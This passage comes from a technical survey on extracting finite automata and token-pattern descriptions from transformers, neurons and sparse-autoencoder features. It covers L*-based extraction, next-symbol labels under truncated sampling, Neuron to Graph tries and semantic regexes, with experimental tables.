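| Only 1s | 2 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.042 | 0.988 |
| First symbol decides | 3 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.676 | 1.000 |
| Brackets, depth one | 3 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.045 | 1.000 |
| Brackets, depth two | 4 | 3, 4 and 3 | 1.000 | 0.060 | 0.712 |

For brackets of depth one, sequence accuracy is perfect, but almost all of the model's marks are wrong. A random string usually breaks the bracket rule within a few symbols, so nearly every position lies in the garbage state. The extracted machine accounts for almost all of the marks. Automaton extraction clearly succeeded here, since it found a rule that the usual score did not reveal. For depth two, the match is less close, and the three models did not all yield the same machine.

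For languages without a garbage state, the learner recovered the target machine, apart from one time-out on Parity. Parity has no garbage state because any binary string can be extended to one with an even number of ones, so valid training strings cover all its states.

In a second experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained the models on random strings, with each position labeled by the target DFA's state. The extracted automata now included the garbage state, and for brackets of depth one the extraction returned all three states. The earlier omission was therefore due to the training data, not a limitation of one-layer transformers.

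*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* describes a similar gap in a transformer trained on brackets nested to any depth. On the correctly nested strings that the researchers sampled, the extracted grammar was exactly the intended one. But the learner treated every badly nested string as rejected without querying the model. When the researchers allowed those queries, the model accepted 9,535 of 12,001 badly nested strings, 5,071 with surplus opening brackets and 4,464 with surplus closing brackets. The learner selected these strings as it ran, so the proportion does not estimate the model's error rate on badly nested strings in general. As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure on 15 targets known to be correct, which accepted none of the 24,228 badly formed strings tested.

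The problem is likely to recur in large language models, which developers first train on human-written text, without labelled examples of impossible text. A component's behaviour on strings outside that text may be arbitrary, as with the missing garbage state. A researcher extracting an automaton from the component must decide whether to include such strings in the declared domain.

### When attention saturates

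Even an exact match with the target machine can break down on long strings. The first version of the paper traces the cause to softmax attention, which divides a fixed total weight among all positions. Suppose a string contains a single 0 among $n$ symbols, and the head gives that 0 a weight $r$ times as large as it gives each 1. The share of attention that the 0 receives is

$$\frac{r}{r + n - 1}.$$

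With $r = 50$, the 0 gets 34% of the attention in a string of 100 symbols, but only 5% in a string of 1,000. In 2020, Michael Hahn proved the general result that changing one input symbol in a transformer with soft attention changes the resulting vector by at most a constant divided by the string length $n$. If the correct state depends on that one symbol, the model fails to track the state once strings are long enough.

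Adriaensen and Maene used the extracted machines to work out where this should happen. In the language that contains only 1s, a single 0 anywhere puts the machine in the garbage state permanently. The hardest case for attention is therefore one 0 followed by a long run of 1s. On such a string, the model gave the wrong state from position 54 onwards. A model trained on the language in which the first symbol decides membership failed on the same kind of string from position 132.

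Random tests missed the first of these failures. The chance that a random binary string begins with a 0 and 53 ones is one in $2^{54}$, or about one in 18 quadrillion, and any further 0 helps the model recover. The model therefore had a perfect score on random strings of 1,000 symbols, as did the extracted machine, which was identical to the target. But the machine does not fully describe the model on strings of every length. The description would need a stated maximum length, and because the failure was found by a manual search, there may be other undiscovered failures below that length.

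The results of the second experiment show how much the extracted machine can differ from the model. The F1 scores again compare the two.

| Language | States in the target | States extracted | F1 at length 10 | At 100 | At 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| First symbol decides | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.525 |
| Brackets, depth one | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
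| Brackets, depth two | 4 | 4 once, two time-outs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1s, with a length divisible by 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.436 |
| 1s, with a length divisible by 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.537 | 0.264 |
| Parity | 2 | 2 twice, one time-out | 0.982 | 0.610 | 0.551 |

For the two languages based on length, the extracted machines have the right number of states, but the models no longer match them at length 100. The models had learned the rule only up to about the training length, and the search for counterexamples presumably stopped before it reached long enough strings to show this. Extracting the exact target machine is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. Two of the three extractions for Parity, which is hard for transformers for reasons connected with counting, were misleading in the same way.

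For brackets of depth two, by contrast, the time-outs seem to point to a real fault. Two of the three extractions timed out, although the models score perfectly on random strings of 1,000 symbols. Almost every random string reaches the garbage state early, so the perfect score barely tests the other three states. On the valid string 0101…, the model Adriaensen and Maene examined began to confuse those states with the garbage state at position 13, well within the training length.

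They also checked whether the final vectors behave like states. For each state, they collected strings that lead the extracted machine back to it and measured the average cosine similarity between the model's vectors on those strings and their mean vector. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. For the two-state machine in which the latest symbol determines the state, the average was above 0.999 for both states. For brackets of depth one, it was 0.992 for the garbage state but only 0.774 and 0.845 for the other two. On strings longer than about ten symbols, the vectors for those two states turned towards the direction of the garbage state. For Parity, the vectors never settled into one direction per state.

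Adriaensen and Maene hypothesise that a one-layer transformer generalises when a limited number of symbols determines the state, such as the latest symbol, the first one, or a 0 anywhere in the string. When no short stretch of text determines the state, as in a long run of alternating brackets, the model has nothing to attend to that would keep its answer stable. The hypothesis fits the languages they tried, but they had not yet tested it by intervening on the models.

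### What the automata reveal about heads

All these machines describe the output of the whole model. The final vector combines the contributions of all four heads with everything else the layer computes, and the extraction records only which group the combined vector falls into. A model that relies on only one head can therefore yield the same automaton as a model that divides the task among all four.

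In the first version of the paper, Adriaensen and Maene examined individual heads by a different method, plotting each head's attention on a single string, 010101 preceded by a beginning marker. In the model for strings of 1s, two heads attended strongly to the 0s, and a third did so whenever the current symbol was a 1. In the model for the language in which the first symbol decides membership, one head attended almost exclusively to the first position. They also trained a model on the depth-two bracket rule with the garbage state removed, so that forbidden symbols have no effect. In that model, one head attended to the current symbol and one to each of the two symbols before it.

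These patterns are consistent with the automaton. If the state depends on the latest few symbols, some part of the model has to read them. But the automaton does not show which head does so, and a plot of one six-symbol string cannot establish what a head does on other strings. Strong attention also does not prove that the head affects the answer. Adriaensen and Maene left ablations, which involve removing a head and observing the effect, to later work.

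Ablation would combine well with extraction. A researcher could replace one head's output with its average, extract the automaton again and compare it with the original. If two states merge, the head supplied information that the model needs to tell them apart. If nothing changes, the head may be irrelevant, or another head may supply the same information. In either case, the new automaton would describe the model without the head, not the head's own input-output behavior.

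*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) converts small transformers into programs in a language modelled on the transformer architecture. The transformers generalise to longer inputs than they were trained on, and some were trained on formal languages. Unlike the states of a DFA, steps in these programs can correspond to attention.

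## The strings a transformer language model can generate

A language model gives every next token a nonzero probability, so in principle it can generate any string. But text generators usually discard the least likely tokens at each step and sample from the rest, which makes some strings impossible. The strings that remain possible are the model's truncated support. Bhattamishra and colleagues extended L\* to learn a DFA for this set, and tried it on transformers they had trained themselves and on two pretrained language models.

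### What the sampling rule allows

A string is in the truncated support if the sampling rule allows each token given the ones before it, and allows the model to stop after the last one. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the common rules. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability.

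Suppose a model trained on brackets gives 60% to a closing bracket, 38% to an opening bracket and 2% to stopping. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 sets the cutoff at 5% of the highest probability, which is 3% here, so the model can't stop at this point. The cutoff falls when the model is less certain, which is the rationale for min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024). Top-k suits bracket languages badly because it always allows the same number of tokens, while the number of valid next symbols varies with the depth.

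*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) explains why a cutoff can remove a model's mistakes. If the model gives each valid token at least 95% of its true probability, the invalid tokens together get at most 5% of the probability, and a fixed cutoff of 5% removes them all. It may also remove rare valid tokens. The truncated support therefore depends on the truncation rule as well as the model. In one of Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments, raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 increased the number of wrong strings from 2 to more than 500.

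Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues had already learned probabilistic automata from language models under such constraints in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024). A DFA for the truncated support is coarser because it records only which tokens are possible.

### Next-symbol labels

Next-symbol labels record, for each prefix of a string, whether the prefix is a complete string of the language and which symbols may come next. For example, in the language of brackets nested at most two deep, the labels for the string `()` record that the prefix `(` is not a complete string and that either `(` or `)` may come next.

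| Prefix | Complete | `(` may follow | `)` may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | yes | no |
| `(` | no | yes | yes |
| `()` | yes | yes | no |

A string of *N* symbols over an alphabet of *k* has (*k* + 1)(*N* + 1) labels, so this one has nine. A DFA is correct on a string only if it matches all of them. One forward pass of a language model is enough to get every label, because the experimenter can apply the sampling rule at each position. Strictly, "may follow" means that some complete string continues that way. The sampling rule gives the same answer as long as generation always ends.

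The labels give information about strings outside the language. A learner that receives only strings of 1s can't determine whether the language contains all binary strings or only strings of 1s, but the label "0 may not follow" rules out the first possibility. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that, for any non-empty regular language, every wrong DFA disagrees with the labels of at least one valid string.

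### From a disagreement to a counterexample

The learner first samples a set of labelled strings from the model. It then runs L\*, but compares each hypothesis with the labels of these strings instead of making an equivalence query. To answer a membership query, the experimenter checks whether the sampling rule allows every token of the string and a stop at the end. In a new kind of query, the generation query, the experimenter gives the model a prefix and the model generates a continuation.

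Suppose the model has learned the bracket language perfectly and the learner has sampled only `()`. Membership queries show that the empty string is in the language and that `(` and `)` are not. The first hypothesis has two states, one accepting and one rejecting. Either bracket leads from the accepting state to the rejecting state. From the rejecting state, `(` leads to the same state and `)` leads back to the accepting state.

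This DFA accepts `()`, but it allows `)` as the first symbol, which the model can't generate. L\* can't use that disagreement directly, because it needs a complete string on which the two differ. The learner therefore searches its DFA for the shortest way to complete `)` into an accepted string, which is to add another `)`. The DFA accepts `))` but the model can't generate it, so `))` is an ordinary counterexample, and L\* adds a dead state in response.

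The second hypothesis describes brackets nested only one deep. It forbids a second `(` after the first, while the label allows one. The learner needs a valid string beginning with `((`, but its DFA can't supply one because it rejects all of them. Finding one by membership queries could take exponentially many attempts. A single generation query can supply one. If the model continues `((` with `))`, the result is `(())`, which the model can generate but the DFA rejects. L\* then adds the fourth state, and the DFA is correct.

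The third kind of disagreement, over whether a prefix is complete, needs no conversion because the prefix is already a counterexample. Each disagreement uses at most one generation query and adds at least one state. Plain L\* with the same sample would have stopped at the first hypothesis because that DFA correctly accepts `()`.

The learner treats any string with a forbidden symbol as rejected, whatever the model would do after that symbol. For the transformers in the previous section, the same convention hid the missing garbage state. It is appropriate here because a model generating its own text never produces such a string. The DFA does not describe how the model reacts when a user types such a string.

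### The guarantee and its distribution

Bhattamishra and colleagues prove a PAC guarantee for this method, provided that the model's support is a regular language. The parameter ε bounds the probability that the DFA gets any label wrong on a random string from the model. The running time is polynomial in the number of states, 1/ε, 1/δ and the length of the longest generated string.

The strings are sampled from the model's own distribution. A learner that relied on rejected strings would also need a distribution over those, and there is no natural one. If the model allows a wrong symbol after a common prefix, the label for that prefix shows the error even if no sampled string continues with that symbol. An error after a prefix that the model almost never generates can still go unnoticed.

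For the largest language in the experiments, with 86 states and eight symbols, the standard counting argument gives a sample size of about 313,000 strings at ε = δ = 0.01, but 100 strings were nearly always enough in practice.

If the support is not regular, the guarantee no longer holds and a generation query might never finish, although this did not happen in the experiments. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* offers an alternative for brackets nested to any depth, and estimates how far the model departs from the grammars the method can learn.

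### What the labels can't do alone

Without queries, the richer labels do not make DFAs easy to learn. The proof starts from a language of binary strings of length *N* that is hard to learn from examples. The new language consists of binary strings of length *N* + 1 whose first *N* symbols form a string in the hard language or whose last symbol is 1. Before position *N*, either symbol may follow and no prefix is complete, so the labels are the same for every string. After *N* symbols, 1 may always follow, and 0 may follow exactly when the first *N* symbols form a string in the hard language. Predicting whether 0 may follow is therefore the same as the original problem, and the new DFA has at most *N* + 1 extra states.

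The result also rules out any efficient method of training neural networks to predict the labels in every case. Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) had published it the year before in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the result contradicts an older conference abstract, *The Next Symbol Prediction Problem*, which claimed that regular languages are efficiently learnable from these labels alone.

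Membership queries that return all the labels make some hard cases easier. The combination lock of 20 binary symbols can take 1,048,575 ordinary queries but at most 20 of these, because the labels reveal the correct symbols one at a time. Other cases stay hard, such as the language of all strings that end in a secret code of 40 binary symbols, even though its smallest DFA has only 41 states. Any text can still be followed by the code, so both symbols may always come next, and the labels that show this give no information about the code. A query of 1,000 symbols rules out at most 961 of the roughly $10^{12}$ possible codes, so the learner may need over a billion such queries.

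### Recovering known languages

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers with eight layers and a width of 512 to predict the next symbol in strings from 11 regular languages. These were six Tomita grammars, Parity (strings with an odd number of 1s) and four bounded bracket languages with several types of bracket. The smallest DFAs for these languages have 2 to 86 states. The researchers extracted DFAs using min-p with a fraction of 0.05, and ran ten trials for each sample size. The table gives the average number of states for the bracket languages.

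| Bracket types | Maximum depth | States in the target | From 10 strings | From 100 strings | From 1,000 strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 32 | 21.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 41 | 32.5 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 86 | 37.4 | 85.6 | 86.0 |

With 100 strings, the DFAs also matched the labels of new strings almost perfectly. The researchers ran plain L\* on three of the four bracket languages, and it failed to recover the target even with 1,000 strings. For this comparison, they sampled from the model without truncation and labelled each string only as inside or outside the truncated support. About 99.5% of the strings were inside, so plain L\* rarely received a string it should reject. The comparison shows that the labels help, but not that plain L\* would fail with a better search for counterexamples, such as the systematic test suites described earlier.

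In the runs with 100 strings, 83% to 99% of the disagreements on bracket languages involved a symbol that the model allowed and the DFA forbade. This case needs a generation query. Parity and Tomita 5 have no dead state, so any symbol can follow any prefix, and the learner could use only the labels for complete prefixes.

### Finding strings the models get wrong

All 1,000 strings sampled from the transformer trained on Parity were in the language. The learner used the labels of 1,000 strings to extract a DFA in ten seconds. The DFA has 26 states, although Parity needs only two. As with the RNNs, the extra states reflect real departures from the rule, which the samples did not show.

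To find the errors, the researchers ran the extracted DFA and the correct one side by side and searched for strings that only one of them accepts. This gave 1,000 candidates in 16 seconds, and the model was wrong on 987 of them. For example, it can't generate 001 followed by ten 0s, which has an odd number of 1s, but it can generate 001 followed by nine 0s and then 10, which has an even number.

Whether extraction detects such errors depends on the sample. With 100 strings, all ten trials on Parity returned the correct two-state DFA for the language and missed the model's errors. With 1,000 strings, the extracted DFAs averaged 18 states, and judging by the published percentages, seven of the ten trials found an error. A small, familiar automaton may therefore describe the intended rule instead of the model, as in the digit network of Weiss and colleagues.

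Imperfectly trained models for three other languages gave similar results. For two types of bracket nested two deep, the extracted DFA had 189 states instead of 8 and showed that the model could end a long valid string with an extra closing bracket. Longer training removed the errors for these three languages. The researchers kept the imperfect Parity model as an example.

### Two pretrained models

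Bhattamishra and colleagues also applied the method to two pretrained language models from Meta, with one and seven billion parameters, which read bytes instead of tokens. Each prompt described a regular language and gave examples. They restricted the output to two symbols and a newline, which marked the end of a string, and used top-p with p = 0.9. They learned each DFA from 100 strings and tested it on 1,000 new ones. Agreement in the table is the share of test strings for which the DFA gets every label right.

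| Language | 1B: states | 1B: agreement | 1B: agreement of the intended DFA | 7B: states | 7B: agreement | 7B: agreement of the intended DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 2 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 4 | 7 | 99.5% | 0% | 35 | 99.6% | 0% |
| Tomita 7 | 61 | 99.8% | 72.1% | 128 | 96.4% | 76.6% |
| Parity | 31 | 99.2% | 0% | 39 | 98.1% | 2.7% |
| Brackets, depth four | 53 | 94.0% | 22.9% | 99 | 97.8% | 73.3% |

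The extracted DFAs describe the models far better than the intended rules do, except where the 7B model follows the rule exactly. But a score of 0% can exaggerate the difference. For Tomita 2, the 1B model's extracted DFA differs from the intended one on only two strings. Every string begins with the empty prefix, so one wrong label there makes every string count as wrong.

The researchers also compared the two models by listing strings that only one of the extracted DFAs accepts. On brackets, the 1B model sometimes left one or two unclosed or nested them too deeply, but did not seem to add extra closing brackets. On Tomita 7, it allowed too many alternations between 0s and 1s, while the 7B model wrongly excluded some simple strings such as 00000. On Parity, they found no pattern. Most of the DFAs were too large to interpret from their diagrams, so the researchers looked for patterns in the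 mismatched strings and used the DFAs to check those patterns.

These DFAs describe a model together with one prompt, one sampling rule and a three-symbol vocabulary. The method can fail even under those restrictions. With two types of bracket nested up to four deep, fewer than 30% of the 7B model's strings were valid. The learner exceeded 1,000 states without matching its sample, and a partial DFA with about 384 states had 64% agreement.

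### Limits of scale

Describing a poorly trained model typically takes an automaton with thousands of states, and the learner becomes very slow at about 1,000. It spends most of its time closing the table, and a large vocabulary would make this step slower. Some runs had not finished after a day. Storing earlier answers and processing queries in batches would help, but would not change how the running time grows.

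The same text can often be split into tokens in several ways, and the model may treat these splits differently. A DFA over tokens therefore can't simply be read as a rule about text.

Bhattamishra (2026), in *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*, expects any faithful automaton for a modern language model to be enormous, perhaps with millions of states, and asks what practical use it would have. This is one reason to extract automata from single components, whose behaviour may be much simpler than the whole model's.

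### What a component would need to be the teacher

The whole model can answer generation queries because it writes text. An attention head only turns vectors into other vectors, but a learner can still find out a great deal about it by choosing the input vectors. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) study a simplified head of width *d* that outputs one number. A single input vector receives all the attention, so *d* single-vector queries reveal how the head converts vectors into output. With two vectors, the output reveals how the head divides its attention between them, which gives one linear equation for its attention weights. Another *d*² such queries are enough to solve for all the weights. For a width of 768, the total is 590,592 queries.

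When the outputs of several heads are added together, they do not always determine the weights uniquely, because if two heads attend in the same way, only the sum of their contributions affects the result. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge such heads and recover the rest with $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries for *H* heads, or about 28 million for 12 heads of the same width. These methods describe a head completely, but only by giving its weights, which an interpretability researcher can usually read from the model. An automaton would be useful as a simpler account of what those weights do with text.

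One forward pass shows at which prefixes of a text a feature fires, which answers the membership queries for those prefixes. The next-symbol labels are harder to obtain, because no sampling rule determines whether the feature can still fire later. Many features can fire later whatever the text so far. The newline feature, for example, can fire after any text, since two newlines may always follow. It belongs to the same family as the language with the secret code at the end, so these labels would hardly help to distinguish its states.

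Generation queries would still help at the start, when the learner must find a text that makes the feature fire in order to rule out the "always silent" machine. The experimenter could let the language model continue a given prefix until the feature fires. If the feature fires on one token in 10,000, this takes about 10,000 tokens on average, but it could take far longer if the prefix makes the trigger unlikely.

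Optimisation may be faster. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, search for fluent prompts that strongly activate a chosen neuron or direction. *ContextBench* (2025) is a benchmark for such methods. *ADAPT* (2026) notes that an older search method, which ignores fluency, usually produces gibberish. In its own test on 60 features, human raters nearly always recognised a pattern in the prompts with the highest activations, but did so less reliably in the others. An experimenter could adapt such a search by fixing the prefix and changing only what follows.

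A failed search does not prove that the feature can never fire after that prefix. Optimised prompts also can't replace the random sample behind the PAC guarantee, because they don't come from a known distribution. The experimenter would need to draw that sample from ordinary text, taken from a corpus or generated by the model, and rare features would again seldom fire.

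## Neurons and features described by token patterns

A search may find a text that makes a feature fire without showing which parts of the text matter. Neuron to Graph, a 2023 method, identifies those parts by changing the text a little at a time and rerunning the model. Of the three kinds of description in this section, its output is closest to a learned automaton. Semantic regexes look like regular expressions but use a language model to determine what matches. The "finite state automata" that Bricken and colleagues found among features describe how a model continues its own text rather than how one feature responds to its input.

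### From passages to a trie

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, described all 18,432 MLP neurons of a six-layer transformer. They chose a model whose activation function discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once, which tends to make single neurons easier to interpret. For each neuron, they took the 20 training passages that activated it most strongly and used ten to build the description and the other ten to test it.

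The feature that fires on "Tom" after "Hello" can serve as an example. The method has four steps:

1. Pruning finds the token with the highest activation, here "Tom", and removes everything else. It then restores the preceding tokens one by one until the activation on "Tom" is at least half of its value in the full passage. Here that leaves "Hello Tom".
2. A padding token then replaces each remaining token in turn. If the activation falls from $a$ to $a'$, the importance of the replaced token is $1 - a'/a$. Without "Hello" the feature is silent, so "Hello" has an importance of 1. Context tokens of low importance become wildcards.
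3. DistilBERT, a small language model that fills gaps in a text, suggests likely replacements for each important context token. The method keeps the variants that retain at least half of the activation. "Hi Tom" and "Dear Tom" fail, so it discards them.
4. The surviving texts go into a trie, a tree in which texts with the same last tokens share a path. Here the path runs from the root to "Tom", then to "Hello", and then to an end node, which stores the activation as a fraction of the neuron's maximum.

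A program predicts the activation at a token by finding that token below the root of the trie and following the text backwards from there. If it reaches an end node, it predicts the number stored there; otherwise it predicts zero. Building tries for the whole model took about 48 hours on one graphics card, or nine seconds per neuron.

### An automaton without loops

A trie is a finite automaton that reads text from right to left. Its nodes are states, its tokens label the transitions, and its end nodes are accepting states. Because it has no loops, it reads only a fixed number of tokens, and any earlier text has no effect.

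This is enough for the "Tom" and newline features, but many simple rules need a loop. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) mentions a GPT-2 feature that fires on text within quotation marks. If the opening and closing marks are the same character and quotations are never nested, a DFA needs only two states and switches between them at each mark, just as the parity machine does at each 1. A trie needs a separate path for every distance from the opening mark. Its wildcards also match any token, even a closing mark, so some of these paths would wrongly match text after the quotation ends.

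The same problem arises with one of the neurons Foote and colleagues studied. Its activation depends on the phrase "category: reptiles" and on "idae", the ending of scientific family names such as Gekkonidae, appearing a variable distance earlier. A DFA can enter a state when it reads "idae" and stay there for as long as necessary, but the trie covers only the distances in its examples. The published diagram doesn't show this limitation because it leaves out the wildcards.

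Reading backwards can also be an advantage. Suppose a feature fires on "Tom" only if "Hello" came exactly nine tokens earlier. The trie needs one path of ten tokens, eight of them wildcards. A DFA that reads from left to right has to keep track of which of the last nine tokens were "Hello", since a "Tom" could still come exactly nine tokens after any of them. The smallest such DFA has 768 states. An experimenter who suspects such a rule can reverse each string that L\* queries before running the model on it. L\* then learns a DFA that reads from right to left, which here needs only 12 states.

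### Queries without an equivalence test

Each shortened, padded or altered text works as a membership query. L\* would record both positive and negative answers, but Neuron to Graph keeps only the texts that still activate the neuron. A token may therefore be missing from the trie because it didn't activate the neuron or because the method never tried it. DistilBERT suggests likely words, so unusual triggers go untested.

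The method also never adds new text before a pruned passage. The trie for the "Tom" feature predicts that "Hello Tom" activates the feature whatever comes before it, but the only evidence is the handful of passages that contained the phrase. If the feature did not activate inside program code, the trie would be wrong there.

The method measures the trie's accuracy on the ten test passages but does not use the errors to improve the trie. An equivalence test would return those errors to the learner. False positives are easy to look for, because every path through the trie describes a text that should activate the neuron. The experimenter can fill the wildcards at random, add ordinary text in front and run the model. Finding activations that the trie misses is harder, because the experimenter has to record the neuron's activations on a large amount of other text.

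Even with such a search, a trie for the quotation feature would keep growing, with one new path for each distance. L\* avoids this by merging equivalent prefixes, which creates loops. The two methods would work well together because pruning would supply short counterexamples, which keep L\*'s table small, and the importance scores would suggest which tokens need their own symbols in the alphabet.

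### Scores by layer

Foote and colleagues counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, recall is the share of real firings that the trie predicts, and the F1 score combines the two. Foote and colleagues compared the tries with two lookup tables built from the same passages, one storing single tokens and the other storing each token with the five before it.

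| Layer | Precision of trie | Recall of trie | F1 of trie | F1 of single-token table | F1 of table with five preceding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

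The tries beat both tables in every layer, but they perform much worse in later layers. Precision falls faster than recall, and in the last layer about 60% of the predicted firings are false. The patterns in that layer are too broad, presumably because they leave out context that the neuron depends on. Neurons in later layers also respond more often to abstract concepts, which many different words can express.

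A list of tokens, however long, could not fully describe some neurons. Foote and colleagues searched the tries for tokens that appeared both as context and as triggers, and found a neuron that seems to respond to sequences of the form "ab … ab", whatever tokens a and b are. They also found 60 pairs of neurons whose tries overlapped by more than 90%, including a pair in layers 1 and 4 with identical graphs. Since each trie comes from a few passages, two neurons with the same trie may still respond differently to other text.

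Gao and colleagues used an improved version of the method on sparse-autoencoder features, mainly because it takes much less compute than having GPT-4 test English descriptions. They also replaced the features' activations in layer 8 of GPT-2 small with predictions from the tries. They multiplied each feature's predictions by the constant that minimises the squared error, then passed the decoded result to the rest of the model. This preserved more of the model's ability to predict text than explaining only pairs of adjacent tokens would. They nevertheless say the method can capture only very simple patterns.

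*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) applies the method to features that describe a whole step of a model's written reasoning. F1 ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 and was highest when the autoencoder allowed the most activity per step. The high scores may come partly from how often the features fire. On school mathematics problems, one model's features were active on 29% of steps on average, and a description that always predicts firing would have an F1 of 0.45 for a feature that fires that often.

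### Semantic regexes

Exact tokens are a poor way to describe a feature that responds to colours or to politicians. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, therefore designed a pattern language with three basic elements:

- A symbol matches an exact string. `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color".
- A lexeme matches all forms of a word. `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
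- A field matches a category of meaning. `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

Patterns can follow one another, a vertical bar separates alternatives, and a question mark makes an element optional. A context modifier restricts a pattern to a topic, so that "Green" matches in "Green Party" but not in "green apple".

The pattern `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches "a daisy" and "a red rose". If the two fields were fixed word lists, a DFA that reads whole words could detect the pattern with four states: nothing relevant so far, "a", "a" plus a colour, and a complete match. But "rose" is also a colour, and if it is on both lists, "a rose" is both a complete match and the possible start of "a rose tulip", so the DFA needs a fifth state.

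The semantic regex does not determine whether "rose" is a colour. In Boggust and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini decided what matched. Every reader must identify a formal symbol the same way every time, but a language model may answer differently in another sentence or after an update. The pattern therefore has no fixed set of matching strings, and a disagreement with the feature can't conclusively refute it, because the model may have misread the pattern. Boggust and colleagues state that their language is not a regular language. Even its symbols are not fully defined, since the rules don't specify whether "fruit" matches "Fruit".

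An experimenter could make most of these patterns formal by asking the judge once about every word and storing the answers. Without the context modifier, each pattern would then match only a finite list of phrases, as a trie does, because the pattern language has an optional element but no repetition. The context modifier is harder to replace because it requires a judgement about a whole passage.

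### Accuracy and a user study

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two common ways of writing English descriptions. They used 100 features per layer from one autoencoder for GPT-2 and two for Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged all the descriptions. The table shows average scores for GPT-2.

| Score | What it tests | Semantic regex | English, from 20 passages | English, from 5 passages |
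|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | whether texts written from the description activate the feature | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Detection | whether the description separates activating from random texts | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | the same for the activating tokens | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness | whether activating texts match more often than random ones | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Purity | whether the texts that match are activating ones | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
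| Faithfulness | whether the description fits the text the model writes when the feature is turned up | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

They conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as English. These averages support that for clarity, but the better English method scores higher on every other measure for all three autoencoders. On the two Gemma autoencoders, its purity is higher by 0.16 and 0.19. The comparison is not quite even, because the semantic regexes came from 10 passages instead of 20. GPT-4o-mini also worked from a short definition of the pattern language and a few examples, and sometimes misread it.

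Semantic regexes are more consistent than English descriptions. Given different samples of a feature's activating passages, the explainer produced the same semantic regex 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two English methods. This consistency helps researchers notice features that do the same thing. Comparing minimal DFAs would show exactly whether two features' descriptions match the same strings.

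In a user study, 24 AI experts read descriptions of features and wrote three phrases that should activate each feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the strongest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. Participants did as well or better with semantic regexes on nine of 12 features. Boggust and colleagues selected features with accurate descriptions of both kinds, so the study shows how well people understand correct descriptions but gives little evidence of how often descriptions are correct.

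The near misses are also the kind of text that a counterexample search needs. One feature was described in English as responding to "expected to" in predictions about the future. A participant wrote a sentence about not knowing what "expected to" means, and the feature fired strongly, which contradicts the English description but fits `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`. For another feature, the pattern `[:field days of the week:]` failed when participants wrote "Monday" on its own. The feature barely responded, because it needs a full sentence.

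A systematic search would use such results to revise the description. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports an informal version, in which explanation scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its explanation using their activations. With a semantic regex, a program could do part of the search by dropping the optional elements, swapping the alternatives and replacing one word at a time. A judge would be needed only for the fields.

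### Features that trigger each other

Bricken and colleagues describe automata in which one feature makes the model more likely to write a token that activates the next feature. The simplest case has a single feature, which fires on base64, an encoding that turns files into strings of letters and digits. This feature stays active because it makes the model more likely to write more base64.

Two features form a system in Chinese text. The tokenizer has single tokens for common characters but splits rarer ones into two parts.

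| Feature | Fires on | Makes likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a whole character or a second part | a whole character or a first part |
| 2 | a first part | a second part |

Larger systems cover HTML and chat logs. In one of the bigger dictionaries, a chain of features follows a standard phrase from software licences, apparently because the model has memorised it.

Bricken and colleagues point out that these are not circuits in the usual sense, since the features influence each other only through the tokens the model writes and were not trained to work together. They interact because the training text contains these patterns. In models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output, such features might adapt to one another.

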